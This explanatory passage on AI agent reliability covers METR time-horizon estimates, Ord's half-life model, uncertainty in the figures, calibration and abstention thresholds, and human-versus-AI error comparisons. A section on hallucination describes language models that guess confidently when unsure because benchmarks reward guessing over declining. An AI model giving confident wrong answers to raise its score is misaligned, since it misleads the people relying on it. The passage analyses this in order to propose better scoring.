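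In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Few employers would accept an agent that fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simple model for estimating horizons at higher success rates. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time. If its 50 percent horizon is T, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

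2^(−t/T).

To find the 80 percent horizon, set this equal to 0.8. The answer is t = T × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32T. The same calculation gives these figures:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | For a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 23 minutes |

METR's measured time horizons fall faster than Ord's model predicts as the required success rate rises. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, METR originally measured horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), while Ord's model predicts 44 minutes at 80 percent. The later Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours, but its 80 percent horizon was 42 minutes, less than half of Ord's prediction. If the 27-hour agent followed either pattern, its 80 percent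 horizon would be four or five hours.

The likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR examined tasks near GPT-5's horizon, between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's model assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task of a given length. But even short tasks include some that the agent cannot do, so its success rate rises only slowly as tasks get shorter.

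The choice of curve matters even more at 99 percent. The S-shaped curve that METR fits to its data would put GPT-5's 99 percent horizon at about half a minute, whereas Ord's model would put it at two minutes. Neither figure is a measurement. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

### How much the horizons can be trusted

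The 80 percent figures are already hard to estimate. In the forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician reanalysed METR's data and distinguished two meanings of an 80 percent horizon. It can be the length at which a model has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has that chance on a randomly chosen task. The second horizon is shorter because success rates on hard tasks can fall far below 80 percent, while those on easy tasks can rise only to 100. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for the average task and 5 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's own figure of 42 minutes.

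METR researchers replied in the comments that their method comes closer to the random-task meaning, which both sides agreed was more useful. They suspected that the reanalysis had exaggerated the differences between tasks by including rough guesses of how long some tasks take people. A METR statistician who had separated the guesses from the measurements got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones.

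Those guesses affect the 50 percent horizons too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts estimated the human time for 29 percent of METR's 228 earlier tasks, because too few people had completed them. It also reports that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

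Estimates for the best models are especially uncertain, because few tasks are hard enough for them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent.

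The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tested. An error that affects all models equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

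A horizon also applies only to the kind of task that METR tested. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. In November 2026, METR asked agents to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest agents had nevertheless improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

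Horizons for ordinary office work may be much shorter still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which used scores on a different index, and from differences in how each company defined and timed its tasks.

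### Knowing when not to answer

An agent can lower its error rate by declining tasks it will probably get wrong. To do this well, it needs some idea of how likely it is to succeed. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, for example if it is right on 80 percent of the tasks for which it states 80 percent confidence.

Suppose a calibrated agent receives 1,000 questions. It is 95 percent confident about 700 of them, 70 percent confident about 200, and 40 percent confident about 100. Its owner can choose how confident it must be to answer:

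| Minimum confidence | Answers | Errors | Error rate | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 155 | 15.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 900 | 95 | 10.6% | 40 |
| 90% | 700 | 35 | 5% | 180 |

Raising the minimum from 50 to 90 percent prevents 60 errors but loses 140 right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than passing a question to someone else.

Besides calibration, an agent needs discrimination, meaning that it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time could state 70 percent confidence on every question and be perfectly calibrated, but its owner could not tell which answers to reject. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models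 were worse than older ones. A company that wants an agent to refer doubtful cases to its staff should therefore test discrimination on its own cases.

### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models often give a confident wrong answer instead of admitting that they do not know. Part of the cause is the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Many facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. Under the paper's assumptions, if a fifth of such facts appear only once in the training text, a model will get at least about a fifth of them wrong after this stage.

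Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a 1 percent chance of being right therefore raises its expected score by guessing, and developers who want high scores will prefer models that guess.

Kalai and his co-authors propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the rule in advance. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to gain

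p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is smaller. For a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points. Some school examinations have long used similar penalties.

OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, published an example with two of its own 2025 models on a test of obscure facts:

| Result | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
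|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly better by the usual score. If each wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 percent, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5 thinking mini scores −4. A model that declined every question would score zero and beat both. GPT-5 thinking mini, the more cautious of the two, was wrong on 54 percent of the questions it answered, so it still answered too often for that threshold.

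The penalty rewards good judgement about when to answer, but someone still has to choose the threshold t. A doctor looking for possible diagnoses may want suggestions that are probably wrong, but a pharmacist calculating a dose would not. Evaluators who don't know how people will use a model can report results at several thresholds.

### Comparing people with machines

The human error rates in this section cannot be compared directly with those of the AI agents. The fingerprint examiners' 7.5 percent and an agent's failure rate on airline bookings come from different tasks, and each depends on how many hard cases the researchers included. For a fair comparison, researchers have to test people and agents on the same cases, drawn from the work that one of them will do. They also have to check the answer key independently, because an error in it that matches the usual human answer will make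 an agent that disagrees look worse than it is.

Comparisons between people and AI agents should also count people's failures. METR uses the average time of the people who completed a task and ignores those who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raised the AI agents' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because some tasks were harder for people than their recorded times suggested. Epoch AI reports that people succeed on about 73 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer skills. An agent that scored 73 percent would match them, but a reader who assumed that people score 100 percent would think it was far behind.

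The choice of people also affects the comparison, as when driverless cars are compared with average drivers, some of whom were drunk or tired. METR's human testers were skilled professionals, but they knew less about each task than an employee who had worked on the same project for months. The agents lacked this background too, so the comparison was fair, but it compared them with people in the position of a new freelancer. An employer may be deciding whether to replace an experienced employee, who would have that background.

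When people and AI agents are compared, both should have the same right to decline a case and the same number of attempts. If the fingerprint researchers had left out inconclusive decisions, the false exclusion rate would have been 10.9 percent instead of 7.5 percent. Comparing either figure with an agent's error rate calculated the other way would be misleading.

Evaluators should also compare whole working arrangements where they can, including any review of the work. A fingerprint laboratory usually has a second examiner check an identification, and a programmer may review an AI's code before using it. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90 percent success rate might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. The comparison should include the cost of the review and the errors that the reviewer misses.

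Finally, error rates do not measure how much mistakes cost. Suppose a clerk makes ten mistakes in 1,000 invoices, and each costs $20 to correct. An agent makes four mistakes in the same number of invoices. Three cost $20 each, but the fourth pays $5,000 to the wrong company. The clerk's mistakes cost $200 and the agent's cost $5,060. A short test could easily miss such a rare mistake, so the owner would need a much longer trial or a payment limit that the agent cannot change.
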